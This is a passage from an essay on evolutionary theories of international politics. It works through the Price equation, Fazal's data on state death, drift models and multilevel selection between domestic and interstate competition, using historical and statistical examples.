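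In a third version no state dies, and we weight states by their power instead of counting them equally. The militarised states begin with 40 percent of the region's power. Their power grows by half, while that of the others stays the same. Fitness (w) is now the factor by which a state's power grows, so it is 1.5 for militarised states and 1 for the rest. Average fitness is (0.4 × 1.5) + (0.6 × 1) = 1.2. The covariance is 0.6 − (1.2 × 0.4) = 0.12, and dividing it by average fitness gives a selection term of 0.10. This accounts for the entire rise in the militarised share of power, from 0.40 to 0.50.

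The militarised states would also reach 50 percent if they seized 10 of the other states' 60 points and total power stayed fixed, though this would affect their neighbours differently. Godfrey-Smith's stricter summary requires different rates of reproduction, and growth is not reproduction. But weighting states by power makes sense for theories about which states shape world politics.

| What happens | Selection term | Transmission term | Militarised share at the end |
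|---|---|---|---|
| One unmilitarised state dies | +0.044 | 0 | 0.44 |
| One unmilitarised state dies and three others copy | +0.044 | +0.333 | 0.78 |
| Militarised states grow by half, weighted by power | +0.100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One unmilitarised state dies and two militarised states disarm | +0.044 | −0.222 | 0.22 |

In the last row, selection favours militarism, yet militarism becomes rarer. Nettle demonstrates the same thing with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each new singer learns from five earlier ones. In one version, selection favours simplicity because learners prefer singers with simple songs. In another, there is no selection because learners choose teachers at random, but they forget details and fill the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, selection opposes simplicity because learners prefer singers with complicated songs, but they forget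 so much that songs become simpler anyway. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical. Similarly, we could not tell from a graph of rising militarism whether selection had caused it.

A large transmission term also does not prove that states copied one another. Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021), in *Culture without copying or selection*, argue that people can come to share a trait because each transforms what they encounter in the same direction. Three governments might introduce conscription in the same decade because they all fear the same empire, without any of them having studied a neighbour's law. The equation would give 0.333 whether they had copied one another or responded separately to the same threat.

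The split between selection and transmission also depends on whether we accept Rendall's idea that imitators are a state's students and therefore a kind of offspring. If we do, the four militarised states in the second case have seven descendants: themselves and the three states that copied them. The copying states no longer count as descendants of their earlier selves. The average of w times z becomes 0.7, so the covariance is 0.7 − 0.36 = 0.34, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.378. Every descendant now has the same trait as its parent, so the transmission term is zero and the whole rise counts as selection, although the events are the same.

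Both calculations are valid. The three states that copied militarism are survivors that changed if we count states, and new carriers of militarism if we count its spread. A theorist who counts the spread of militarism can properly speak of cultural selection, but evidence for that is not evidence that unmilitarised states were dying or shrinking. People debating "selection among states" can seriously misunderstand each other if one side is counting states and the other is counting the spread of militarism.

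Nettle would reserve the word "Darwinian" for processes with clear lines of descent in which selection accounts for much of the change. He associates Lamarck with the transmission term, because Lamarck thought that organisms changed in useful directions to meet their needs. Darwin's distinctive idea was that useful design could arise without such directed change. By this standard, three states that reform their armies because they need better ones are adapting in a Lamarckian way. Godfrey-Smith (2007) is more permissive. He thinks natural selection can act on variation directed towards a useful end, though selection may then explain less of the result.

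### State, regime or practice

The two ways of counting reflect an old dispute in biology about what selection acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates a debate about replicators from one about interactors. Replicators are things that get copied, such as genes, and interactors are things that face their environment as single units and do well or badly in it, such as animals. Armies invade states, so a state is a natural interactor. Other governments copy practices such as conscription, so a practice is the natural candidate for a replicator.

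A regime, meaning a system of rule such as a monarchy or a one-party state, is another possible unit. France has survived as a state through two empires and four earlier republics, but each of those regimes ended. Deaths are therefore more frequent among regimes than among states. A regime can also have a clear parent. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across much of eastern Europe, closely modelled on its own. But regimes also fall to coups, elections and revolutions, so their deaths are weaker evidence of what anarchy selects for.

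If the practice is the unit, parentage is somewhat easier to trace, since a conscription law can have an identifiable model even when the state that passes it has no parent. Nettle considers a similar move from singers to individual performances of a song. The drawback, he notes, is that people become part of the environment in which songs compete. States would likewise become the environment in which military practices spread, and a practice can spread without helping those who adopt it. Nettle mentions the possibility that small families became common because people imitated those with successful careers, who tended to have fewer children. If all ten states militarised by imitation, they might end up poorer and no safer than before.

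Waltz's argument requires the state to be the unit of selection, because he claims that states suffer for neglecting their security. Rendall can use both states and practices as units, because his definition of fitness includes a state's influence through its imitators. That makes his theory broader but harder to test, since one state can gain territory while another gains imitators. Lewontin allowed that anything from molecules to ecosystems may evolve if it has variation, reproduction and heritability. He also complained in 1970 that biologists had produced a great deal of theory about selection on units other than individual organisms and almost no direct evidence for it.

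### Whether the vocabulary helps

The political theorist Samuel Bagg (2017) argues in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* that even if states, regimes or practices meet the conditions to some degree, social scientists could go on working much as they do now. He thinks Darwinian principles probably apply to human society in some form, but he treats whether researchers should therefore change their methods as a separate question. He makes his own case harder by assuming that every social practice of interest is an adaptation.

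Bagg thinks the main tool Darwinism offers is the habit of asking whether a trait exists because it increased fitness. Biologists use it well because they can concentrate on a few needs, such as finding food and avoiding predators. Bagg gives three reasons why it adds less in social science. Many more pressures act on a cultural practice. Researchers can seldom run controlled experiments to separate them. And when researchers do find good evidence that a practice was adaptive, they have usually considered that explanation already, because people know their own institutions far better than they know an unfamiliar species. Historians, for example, could suggest without Darwinism that states kept conscription because it helped them win wars.

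The economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen are leading defenders of generalised Darwinism, the view that variation, inheritance and selection operate in societies as well as in nature. In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), which predates Bagg's article, they predict that Darwinism will transform the social sciences as it transformed biology. They claim only that societies and nature are alike at a high level of abstraction, so human foresight and the absence of genes do not refute them. Bagg accepts this but objects to the step from a shared abstract structure to new methods. He notes that Howard Aldrich and colleagues, in a 2008 defence of generalised Darwinism, acknowledged as legitimate the criticism that the concepts might apply to society without being very useful there.

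Houkes (2012), in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, raises a related doubt about models that treat culture as a second system of inheritance alongside genes. He questions how much some of them add to the explanations specialists already have.

Bagg's argument is persuasive about single cases. If the archives show that a war minister studied Prussia's army and copied it, calling the result "selection" adds no explanation. The argument is less persuasive about whole populations of states, where historians can easily study the survivors and forget the rest. Generalised Darwinists can fairly reply that researchers who use their concepts have to specify what the unit is, what counts as its offspring and how many similar states failed. A researcher who had done so would not mistake the spread of conscription from four states to seven for evidence that weak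 states were being eliminated.

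## How often do states die, and do the less competitive die first?

Waltz expected states that neglect their security to suffer for it. If they suffered mainly by dying, anyone could test his claim by comparing the states that died with those that survived. But state deaths like those of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union annexed in 1940, are rare. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz conceded that the death rate among states is "remarkably low", and he could name only four cases.

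Waltz replies that great powers still rise and fall in rank, but this makes competition look much milder. A government can put up with a bad army for decades if it risks only slipping from third place to sixth, but not if it risks conquest. So it matters how many states have died, and whether they were the ones that competed badly.

### Fifty deaths

Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) was the first systematic study of these questions. Knowt's anonymous study notes on the article, which share its title, give her definition and figures. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state through conquest, prolonged occupation, entry into a federation or dissolution. She took her list of states from the Correlates of War project, an academic collection of data on wars and states since 1816. The list includes only states with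 at least 500,000 people that had diplomatic recognition or belonged to the League of Nations or the United Nations.

According to the notes, 50 states died between 1816 and 1992, 35 of them violently. That is about one death every three and a half years, and one violent death every five. The notes count the deaths as a quarter of the 202 states in the sample, but this share is approximate because they end the period at 1992 in one place and 2003 in another.

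In *State Death* (2007), Fazal observes that about half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. That is much higher than a quarter, partly because the 202 states include dozens that became independent after 1945, when violent deaths had almost stopped. The states that existed in the nineteenth century are a better guide to how harsh competition was then.

When a state dies and later returns, Fazal enters it in her data as a new case, so that knowing about its return does not affect how she classifies its death. This is sensible for measuring danger, since nobody in 1940 knew which occupied countries would recover their independence. It is less suitable for measuring selection, because a state's traits can survive what she counts as a death. Germany occupied Belgium in 1940, but after the liberation Belgium had the same constitution and much the same institutions as before.

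Fazal analysed the deaths with event history analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It follows each state year by year and compares those that die with others that are still at risk. The version she used, the Cox model, has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

- h(t) is a state's hazard, meaning its risk of dying at time t if it has survived until then.
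- h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the risk for a state whose characteristics all equal zero.
- x₁, x₂ and so on are the state's characteristics. For example, x₁ could be 1 for a state that lies between two rivals and 0 for any other.
- Each β measures how strongly a characteristic raises or lowers the risk.

Being located between two rivals then multiplies a state's hazard by exp(β₁), whatever the baseline hazard is. Statisticians call this multiplier the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means double the risk, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

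Knowt reports a hazard ratio for violent death of about 2.4 for states between two rivals and about 0.06 for the years after 1945. If other states had a 0.5 percent chance of violent death in each year before 1945 (an invented baseline), a state between rivals would have had a 1.2 percent chance. Over fifty years, the chance would be about 22 percent for other states and 45 percent for states between rivals. After 1945, these fifty-year chances would fall to about 1.5 and 3.5 percent. Scholars have proposed several causes for this decline, including a norm against conquest.

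The results for power and alliances fit neorealism less well. Neither had a statistically significant effect on violent death, and Fazal calls the relationship between power and survival "tenuous". She also reclassified countries in Cold War Europe as buffers, left out the deaths of the Second World War, and added the Soviet Union's satellites, but none of these changes altered the main results.

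### States caught between rivals

Fazal calls a state between two rivals a buffer state. She took long-running rivalries from an existing dataset, drew lines between the outer borders of each pair of rivals, and classified the states inside those lines as buffers. She excluded states between rivals separated by an ocean. Her list includes Poland, Belgium, Korea and Jordan.

Buffer states, which lie between rivals, are in danger because neither rival can trust the other not to seize them. Suppose two of the conscript states in the region of ten are rivals, with a small state between them. Each would be content to leave the small state independent, since it keeps the other's army at a distance, but would be much worse off if its rival seized it. Both could promise to respect the small state's borders, but no authority would enforce the promise, so each has a reason to seize it first.

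The small state can do little about this. If its rivals can each send 500,000 soldiers, doubling its army to 100,000 probably won't save it. A larger army might even make it a more valuable ally to one rival, and so a greater worry to the other.

Poland, one of Fazal's case studies, shows how little a state's late effort to protect itself may achieve. Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of it in 1772. Poland then attended to its security, by Waltz's standard, when it allied with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a constitution in 1791 that was meant to give it a working government. Russia invaded the next year, and Prussia joined in the second partition instead of defending its ally. A third partition in 1795 removed Poland from the map.

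A selection theorist could answer that Poland's reforms started far too late. For much of the eighteenth century, any single member of its parliament could block decisions, and the country kept a small army for its size. Prussia also had powerful neighbours on several sides, but it built a large army and became one of the states that divided Poland. If a strong state between rivals becomes a rival itself, then whether a state counts as a buffer in Fazal's sense depends partly on earlier competition. But policy cannot fully explain a state's position, because Poland would have been close to Russia whatever it did.

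Fazal's second case study applies the idea of a buffer loosely. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916, partly because it feared that Germany would gain a foothold in the Caribbean. Fazal had not classified the country as a buffer, but argued that rivalry explained its death too. That is plausible, but an explanation that covers both buffers and non-buffers is harder to refute. The hazard ratios are better evidence because she classified every state by the same rule.

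### If location matters more than conduct

States in certain places die more often than others, so Fazal's result does not mean that states die at random. But other states cannot copy a state's location, and the death of a buffer state does not make the survivors any better at defending themselves.

Suppose the buffer state in the region of ten has a volunteer army and its rivals destroy it. The share of states with conscription rises from 3 in 10 to 3 in 9. If the buffer would have died with conscription too, this rise is no evidence about whether conscription helps states survive. A trait can become more common because the states that have it are in safe locations, even if the trait itself doesn't help them survive, just as coal might make militarism more common.

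However, Fazal's null results are weaker evidence about conduct than they appear. Her measure of power is an index that combines population, industrial output and military resources, so a huge country with a badly run army can outscore a small, vigilant one. The index therefore measures a government's resources more than how carefully it uses them. It also compares a state with the whole world, although the danger usually comes from one or two neighbours. And with only 35 violent deaths, an effect would have to be fairly large to be distinguishable from chance. Among buffers alone, power did slightly reduce the risk of death when Fazal included the non-violent cases.

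Alliances pose another problem, which Fazal anticipated. Governments that expect an attack have the most reason to seek allies, so allied states may die as often as others even if alliances help them survive. Fazal's variable also records only whether a state had an alliance in a given year, so a firm promise from a strong neighbour counts the same as a vague one from a weak and distant state.

Neorealists can also reply that if every government near a powerful rival already takes defence seriously, the data will contain little variation in conduct. In the same way, accident records from a city where every driver wore a seat belt could not show that seat belts save lives. This could well be part of the explanation, but it implies that governments take defence seriously mainly because of foresight, or selection before 1816, rather than because of the deaths that Fazal counted.

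Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute also reliably predicts state death. A government can sometimes avoid such a dispute by giving up a claim, so its choices may affect its survival. But while some states may die because they quarrel over land, others may get into disputes because a stronger neighbour has already decided to take their land.

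### Who counts as a state

The Correlates of War list leaves out many of the states that were most likely to die. For years before 1920, it includes only countries that had formal diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. Fazal notes on her data page, *State Membership in the International System*, the criticism that this rule is extremely Eurocentric. For her 2007 book, she also included countries that had signed treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. She still concluded that geography and changing norms of conquest largely decided which states survived.

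Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, went further and dropped the requirement for relations with Britain and France. A state in their dataset must have autonomy over a population and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors. *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) introduced a second version of the dataset, which lowers the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000.

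| List | Minimum population | States counted |
|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War, as Fazal used it in 2004 | 500,000 | 202 |
| Griffiths and Butcher, first version | 100,000 | 363 |
| Butcher and Griffiths, second version | 10,000 | 482 |

*Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) lists the 120 entries added in the second version, with their dates. All of them had ended by the close of 1944. Since about 195 states exist today, close to 290 of the 482 entries, or 60 percent, must have ended since 1816. A few states appear more than once. The Balinese kingdom of Gianyar, for example, has three entries because it lost its independence three times and regained it twice.

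Many of the added states fell to European empires. Britain conquered Benin in 1897, France took Sikasso in 1898 and the Dutch conquered Badung in 1906. The conquerors had far more money, better weapons and, in most cases, much larger populations, and these differences in power surely mattered. If Fazal's first list left out a large share of the weakest states, it would have made power look less important than it was. Her 2007 list partly corrected this, so the bias probably does not explain the whole result, but repeating her analysis on all 482 entries would be a better test.

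The longer list also includes deaths that look nothing like defeat in battle. Butcher and Griffiths date the end of Brunswick, Waldeck, Lübeck and six other small German states to 18 August 1866, when Prussia made an alliance with its northern neighbours that became the North German Confederation. These states lost their separate foreign policies but kept many of their laws and local institutions. The codebook distinguishes colonisation, conquest, voluntary unification, dissolution and partition, so researchers can separate cases like Brunswick from cases like Benin, which a simple count of deaths would combine.

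Some definitions of state death also add deaths in a later period, when conquest was rare. Lemke's *How States Die* counts Somalia as having died in 1991, when its central government collapsed. By Fazal's definition Somalia did not die, because no other state took over its foreign policy. The deaths Lemke adds by counting collapses from within are weaker evidence than conquests that competition among states was harsh.

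### Half a million villages

Over a much longer period, the number of independent political units has fallen enormously. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, a lecture published in 2005, the anthropologist Carneiro estimated that about half a million existed around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. He put the number in his own time at 193, so it had halved about every 310 years on average. Another figure attributed to Carneiro, 600,000 units in 1000 BC, would make the decline steeper. Both early figures are rough guesses, since nobody counted villages in the Bronze Age, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of a thousand to change the general picture.

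Carneiro attributed the decline to war in places the losers could not escape. In the Amazon, a defeated village could move to another part of the forest and farm there almost as well. On the coast of Peru, villages farmed narrow river valleys with desert on both sides. Once a valley was full, a defeated village had to stay and submit. Villages combined into chiefdoms, stronger chiefdoms conquered weaker ones, and kingdoms eventually formed in some valleys.

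Carneiro argued that barriers around farmland explained why the Inca ruled some ten million people while the Kuikuru of central Brazil stayed independent in a single village of about 145. He thought productive farming was not enough to explain the difference, because the Kuikuru, among whom he had lived, got more food from each unit of land or labour than the Inca did.

This is better evidence for selection than anything since 1816, because it involves many units and a plausible reason why larger ones won. Size helped them, but it is much less clear which of their other traits did, and growth also created new weaknesses. In the sixteenth century, a subject chiefdom broke away from Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, and stopped paying tribute. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia, dealt with the same danger by replacing conquered chiefs with his own relatives. Selection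 could spread such a practice if chiefdoms without it fell apart, but Powhatan seems to have adopted it because he understood the problem.

Carneiro called the trend almost irresistible and expected it to lead towards the political unification of the world. The count of states since 1816 gives this forecast less support. Griffiths and Butcher counted 134 states in 1816 and found that the number fell steeply in the mid-nineteenth century through conquest, accession and unification. It reached its lowest point in 1912. Since 1945 states have multiplied, and hardly any have died violently.

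### Where the competitors come from

Penrose's objection that nothing ensures a surplus of competitors is more pressing now that the number of states has recently grown. Gojon (2023) describes how Penrose strengthened the objection in a 1953 rejoinder, arguing that Alchian had no right to assume intense competition in a model of firms that act at random. Such firms have no particular reason to crowd into a market. People start firms because they expect to make money, so a theory meant to work without motives may still need them to explain where the competitors come from.

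Carneiro's villages fit the Darwinian picture fairly well, because they grew, split and formed more villages until some valleys had no room for another. Modern states instead form through secession, colonial withdrawal and the collapse of empires, none of which depends on existing states producing more states than the land can support. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 members now. Most of the newcomers joined when very few states were dying violently.

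Land is still limited, and a secession takes territory from an existing state. But if nearly every new state lasts for eighty years, surviving that long is weak evidence of how well a state has competed.

Penrose also worried that biological analogies gave the growth of firms an "aura of 'naturalness'" and drew attention away from human decisions and public policy. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, considers this worry neglected. The same could happen with states. Calling the destruction of Poland "selection" may explain part of a pattern, but it could obscure the fact that three governments chose to divide the country and could have chosen otherwise. This doesn't show that the analogy is false, and Penrose later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

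### Luck among a small number of states

When there are only a few competitors, even a real advantage may not win, because of the kind of luck that produces drift. Suppose conscript states win 55 percent of their wars against other states. They would almost certainly win most of a thousand wars, but they would have a 41 percent chance of losing most of five.

In 1958 the statistician Patrick Moran published a simple model of drift in a population of N units, some of which carry a trait. At each step one unit reproduces and one dies, so N stays constant. A carrier is r times as likely to reproduce as a non-carrier, so r is 1.1 if carriers have a 10 percent advantage. Every unit is equally likely to die.

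The number of carriers rises by one when a carrier reproduces and a non-carrier dies. It falls by one when the reverse happens. A rise turns out to be exactly r times as likely as a fall, however many carriers there are. The number of carriers therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who has a slight edge in every bet and plays until he has either nothing or all N coins. The standard solution to the gambler's problem gives the chance that a trait which starts in one unit will spread to all of them:

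P = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

If the trait makes no difference, r is 1 and the chance is 1/N. The table compares 8 units, a plausible number of great powers, with 200, roughly the number of states today.

| Effect of the trait on reproduction | Chance of taking over among 8 | Chance of taking over among 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces it by 10% | 8.4% | Less than 1 in 10 billion |
| None | 12.5% | 0.5% |
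| Raises it by 10% | 17.0% | 9.1% |
| Doubles it | 50.2% | 50.0% |

A 10 percent advantage raises a trait's chance of taking over from 12.5 to 17 percent among 8 units, and from 0.5 to 9.1 percent, about eighteen times as high, among 200. A useful trait that starts in one of 200 units still usually disappears, because its only carrier may die before reproducing. But a trait that does take over a population of 200 was very probably not harmful, whereas among 8 units a harmful trait is half as likely to take over as a helpful one.

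The difference is even clearer if half the units start with the trait. With a 10 percent advantage, the trait spreads to every unit 59 percent of the time when there are 8 units and more than 99.9 percent of the time when there are 200.

The model is much simpler than international politics. It assumes that:

- The number of units stays fixed, and a copy of some existing unit replaces each one that dies.
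- All units are the same size, and any of them can replace any other.
- The trait's advantage stays the same however many units have it.
- No unit changes its trait on purpose, and no new traits appear.

None of this is true of states. When Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland, no new state replaced it. Conscription also helps a state less once its neighbours have it. A "death" in the model could instead mean a state giving up its institutions, and a "birth" its copying another's, but governments choose whom to copy and can change their minds. The percentages therefore only illustrate how hard it is to infer an advantage from success when there are few competitors and the advantage is small. They are not estimates for real great powers.

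Waltz and Rendall both build their theories mainly around great powers, the smallest group of states. If five of eight great powers share an expansionist ideology, its prevalence could easily be due to luck or to the resources those states happened to have. Chance matters less when an advantage is large. A trait that doubles a unit's rate of reproduction does about equally well among 8 units and among 200, so drift is a poor explanation for the victories of industrial empires over states like Benin.

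## Does competition inside states undo competition among them?

An advantage large enough to outweigh chance can still fail to spread if the leaders who adopt it lose office. Suppose a prime minister in the region of ten raises taxes to double the army. Competition among states favours the larger army, because it makes the country harder to invade and better able to invade others. But the prime minister loses the next election to a rival who cuts the army back to its original size.

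### Subversion from within

Biologists call this the problem of group selection. A trait that helps a group can die out if it harms the members who carry it. Vervet monkeys, for example, call out when they see a predator, which warns the troop but draws the predator's attention to the caller. A troop full of callers should outlast a troop without any. Within each troop, though, the monkeys that stay silent benefit from the others' warnings without drawing attention to themselves, so they should leave more offspring.

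The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives a numerical example of a similar case, measured in units of reproductive success. Two altruists who meet get 11 each, and two selfish animals get 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish animal, the altruist gets nothing and the selfish animal gets 20. A pair of altruists therefore has the highest total. But if half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 and selfish animals 12.5, so altruism declines. If altruists met only one another, they would average 11 and selfish animals 5, so altruism would spread.

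Many naturalists of the mid-twentieth century overlooked the problem and assumed that animals evolve to act for the good of the species. George Williams and John Maynard Smith changed most biologists' minds in the 1960s. Even in a group made up entirely of altruists, the descendants of a single selfish mutant can multiply until they swamp the rest. Richard Dawkins called this "subversion from within". It will probably happen before selection among groups can do much to stop it, because animals have much shorter generations than groups.

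Rendall argues that Waltz made the naturalists' mistake. Waltz scorned theories that expect states to risk their survival for international peace, yet he expected leaders to risk their political survival for national security. When critics worried that leaders of new nuclear states might face pressure at home to adopt risky nuclear policies, Waltz answered that "hardy political survivors" such as Saddam Hussein would not commit suicide. Rendall replies that if leaders need risky policies to keep support at home, political survivors will adopt them or lose their place to others who do.

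The difference in timescale is as large in politics as in biology. If a government lasts four years and a state four centuries, politicians go through a hundred rounds of competition in the life of one state. States have a remedy that monkeys lack. They can punish deserters and tax evaders, so that citizens do not benefit from leaving the fighting to others. It is harder to punish a ruler who neglects the national interest, especially one who controls the police.

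Rendall takes an example from Thucydides. In 413 BC the Athenian general Nicias kept a failing army in Sicily because he expected the Athenians to condemn him unjustly if he brought it home. Syracuse and its allies destroyed the army soon afterwards. Nicias weighed the dangers at home and abroad, but Rendall's argument does not require leaders to calculate this way. Other Athenians followed their private ambitions after Pericles died, and the ambitious gained in politics while Athens declined.

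### What domestic competition rewards

Rendall uses multilevel selection, the idea that selection acts at once among groups and among the members within each group, so rivalry among states still has an effect in his account. That rivalry favours traits that bring influence, while domestic competition favours leaders who give their supporters what they want. Rendall thinks this is usually security, because people tend to value what they already have over what they might gain, and because they are easier to kill than states.

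Democracy strengthens this preference, because the voters themselves are taxed for wars and die in them. Open debate also makes it harder to convince them of nationalist myths. Rendall therefore expects democracies to pass up some wars that would increase their influence.

This would explain two things that are puzzling if great powers pursue influence. States often balance against an aggressor when joining it might be the better gamble, and Western Europe did not return to armed rivalry after the Cold War, although Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that it would.

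Athens does not fit the argument well, however. It was a democracy, at least for its male citizens, and its assembly voted to invade Sicily. NATO's expansion does not fit well either, since Rendall himself believes that the United States gained influence and lost security by supporting it. Voters may want to be safe but find it hard to judge which policies will protect them. A politician can win by promising safety through expansion, so domestic competition may favour leaders who *seem* to provide security.

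### Why nationalism spread late

The French Revolution and the Napoleonic Wars showed that nationalism could help a state draw soldiers and effort from its population. Other monarchies held back, though they should have embraced it at once if only rivalry among states had mattered. Rendall argues that they did so because nationalism threatened dynasties that ruled by inheritance, and that politicians who tried to use it lost their positions or their influence. By the late nineteenth century, liberalism had spread and governments had learned to use national feeling for their own purposes. Nationalism then brought power both at home and abroad, which Rendall links to the rivalry that ended in two world wars.

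Prussia fits the outline well. In March 1813, with the state in danger, King Frederick William III called on his people to fight Napoleon. Six years later, in peacetime, he backed the Carlsbad Decrees, under which German governments censored the press and suppressed nationalist student societies. In 1849 his son refused the crown of a united Germany, largely because it came from an elected parliament. Bismarck later united the country under the Prussian king, and nationalism began to support the throne instead of threatening it.

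But the same king, Frederick William, appealed to the people in 1813 and backed the decrees in 1819. He changed his policy because his situation had changed, which is deliberate adaptation, not selection among rulers. The Prussian case is good evidence that domestic incentives can hold back a trait that makes a state stronger, but much weaker evidence that they do so by removing the leaders who carry the trait.

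### Democracies and worker-managed firms

If democracies pass up chances to gain influence, one might expect more ambitious autocracies to overtake them. Rendall answers by comparing democracies to worker-managed firms, in which the employees have ultimate control and usually choose the managers. Because their jobs and often their savings are at stake, the employees may care more about keeping the firm alive than about making the most profit. Rosa Luxemburg argued that such firms must either exploit workers as their competitors do or go broke.

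The evidence is mostly against Luxemburg. Dow (2025), in *The labor-managed firm, Herbert Gintis, and me*, reviews studies from several countries and concludes that worker-managed firms are often at least as productive as similar capitalist firms and last at least as long. A French study he cites found that capitalist firms in many industries would have produced more from the same labour and capital if they had worked the way worker-managed firms did. In Uruguay, worker-managed firms had a 29 percent lower risk of closure, though the difference was large in services and insignificant in manufacturing and transport. Dow thinks worker-managed firms are rare because people seldom start them, not because they perform badly.

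Long survival alone would not prove that worker-managed firms are productive. In *Worker takeovers*, Dean (2024) studied Uruguayan firms that workers had reopened after the previous owners failed. These firms lasted longer than capitalist firms or other worker-managed firms but paid their workers less, so some may have survived because their members accepted low incomes to keep their jobs. Uruguayan law also charges a payroll tax of 15 percent for members of worker-managed firms and 22.5 percent for hired employees. The French comparison therefore supports Rendall better than the survival figures do.

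Rendall believes that democracies have a similar advantage in productivity, and that it made up for their weaker efforts to expand during the Cold War. A democracy with a $2 trillion economy can spend 5 percent of it on arms and match an autocracy that spends 10 percent of $1 trillion. But if the autocracy's economy caught up and both kept spending the same shares, the autocracy would have twice the military budget. The Cold War is also only one contest, and the United States had advantages besides democracy, including a large population, rich farmland and an ocean on either side.

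A more serious problem with the comparison to firms is that states can use force against each other. A capitalist firm cannot send armed guards to seize a cooperative's factory, because the police would stop them. Germany seized Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, however productive their citizens were. Democracies have to turn their wealth into arms or alliances before they are attacked.

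The advantage may also depend on the kind of work. Dow reports that worker-managed firms have their largest productivity advantage where labour or knowledge matters most, and that fewer of them form in capital-intensive or high-risk industries. Democracies might lose much of their advantage if military and economic power came to depend less on willing, well-informed people, as could happen if AI did most of the work.

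### Selectorate theory and the democratic peace

Rendall's claim about what leaders owe their supporters draws on selectorate theory. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) describe a political system by two numbers. The selectorate, S, is the number of people with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs.

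In their example, a leader can spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country or divide the money among supporters. If the leader needs 10 supporters, each would get $100 and prefer the cash. If the leader needs 100, each would get only $10 and prefer the public good. Supporters prefer the public good once W, the number of supporters the leader needs, exceeds 50.

The same arithmetic applies to a war that brings $1,000 in plunder and costs everyone $20. If 10 supporters share the plunder, each gains $80, but if 100 share it, each loses $10. The large coalition has reason to reject this war, but it would welcome one that made every member $30 better off.

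The ratio W/S affects loyalty because it is the chance that a supporter who deserts the leader will have a place in the challenger's later coalitions. If a one-party state has a million party members and the leader needs 1,000 of them, the chance is 1 in 1,000, so supporters have good reason to stay loyal even after a military disaster. In a democracy where half the voters form the winning coalition, the chance is 1 in 2. The conflict between what keeps a leader in power and what helps the country should therefore be worse in autocracies.

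In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999), Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders put more extra resources into a war than autocrats do, and start only wars they expect to win. This differs from the view that democracies are contented and compete less hard. It suggests that they compete less often but harder, and may attack weak countries quite readily. American voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004, the year after the invasion of Iraq.

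The theory may not predict even this much. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, show that it clearly predicts peace between democracies only with a few modelling choices that its core assumptions do not justify. The same is true of its prediction that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. They may instead provide club goods, which benefit one group and exclude others. A democratic government could then fight a war that benefits its own voters while other people suffer most of the deaths.

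The peace between democracies is well established, but there is no settled explanation for it, as Goldsmith, Semenovich and colleagues observe in *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict*. Studies often compare whole regime types, which tests theories about individual institutions only indirectly. If domestic competition simply selected cautious leaders, democracies should be peaceful towards autocracies as well. *An interactive model of democratic peace* offers some support for this prediction. It finds that two unlike regimes can remain at peace if their average level of democracy is high.

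But Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, finds that closer trade is associated with fewer militarised disputes between two democracies, while the link is weak or almost absent for other pairs. Voters' potential losses from a war may restrain a democracy much less when its trading partner is an autocracy. The evidence fits Rendall's claim that domestic institutions matter, but it does not distinguish the effect of selecting cautious leaders from the effects of bargaining, shared values or the other side's behaviour.

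### When each level dominates

Rendall takes his rule for which level of competition dominates from Johnson, Price and Van Vugt's (2013) work on firms in *Darwin's invisible hand*. Firms whose employees work for the common good should prevail where competition among firms is frequent and severe, but where it is rare and weak, employees can look after themselves at the firm's expense. Peter Turchin, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Cultural Multilevel Selection*, similarly argues that intense competition among western European states forced rulers and commoners to cooperate, although rulers would rather have had absolute power and commoners would rather not have paid taxes.

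The frequency of war can greatly affect how much power expansionist governments hold. Suppose they control 40 percent of a region's power, and each war increases their states' power by half while other states' power stays the same. The first war then raises their share to 50 percent. Over the next decade, cautious domestic rivals replace a fifth of the expansionist governments, which brings the share back to 40 percent. With a war every decade, expansionists can hold that share indefinitely. With a war every fifty years, five decades of such losses reduce it to about 16 percent before the second war and about 7 percent before the third.

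The table gives the share at which expansionists settle for different rates of domestic replacement, measured just before each war.

| Expansionist governments replaced per decade | War every 10 years | War every 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 32% |
| 10% | 70% | 0% |
| 20% | 40% | 0% |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that no expansionist ever replaces a cautious leader and that war does not affect who holds office. Real wars do affect who holds office. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, but in May 1940 Parliament's anger over the failed campaign in Norway helped bring down Neville Chamberlain and put Winston Churchill in power. Severe danger abroad can change which leaders domestic competition favors, so competition inside states need not work against competition among them.

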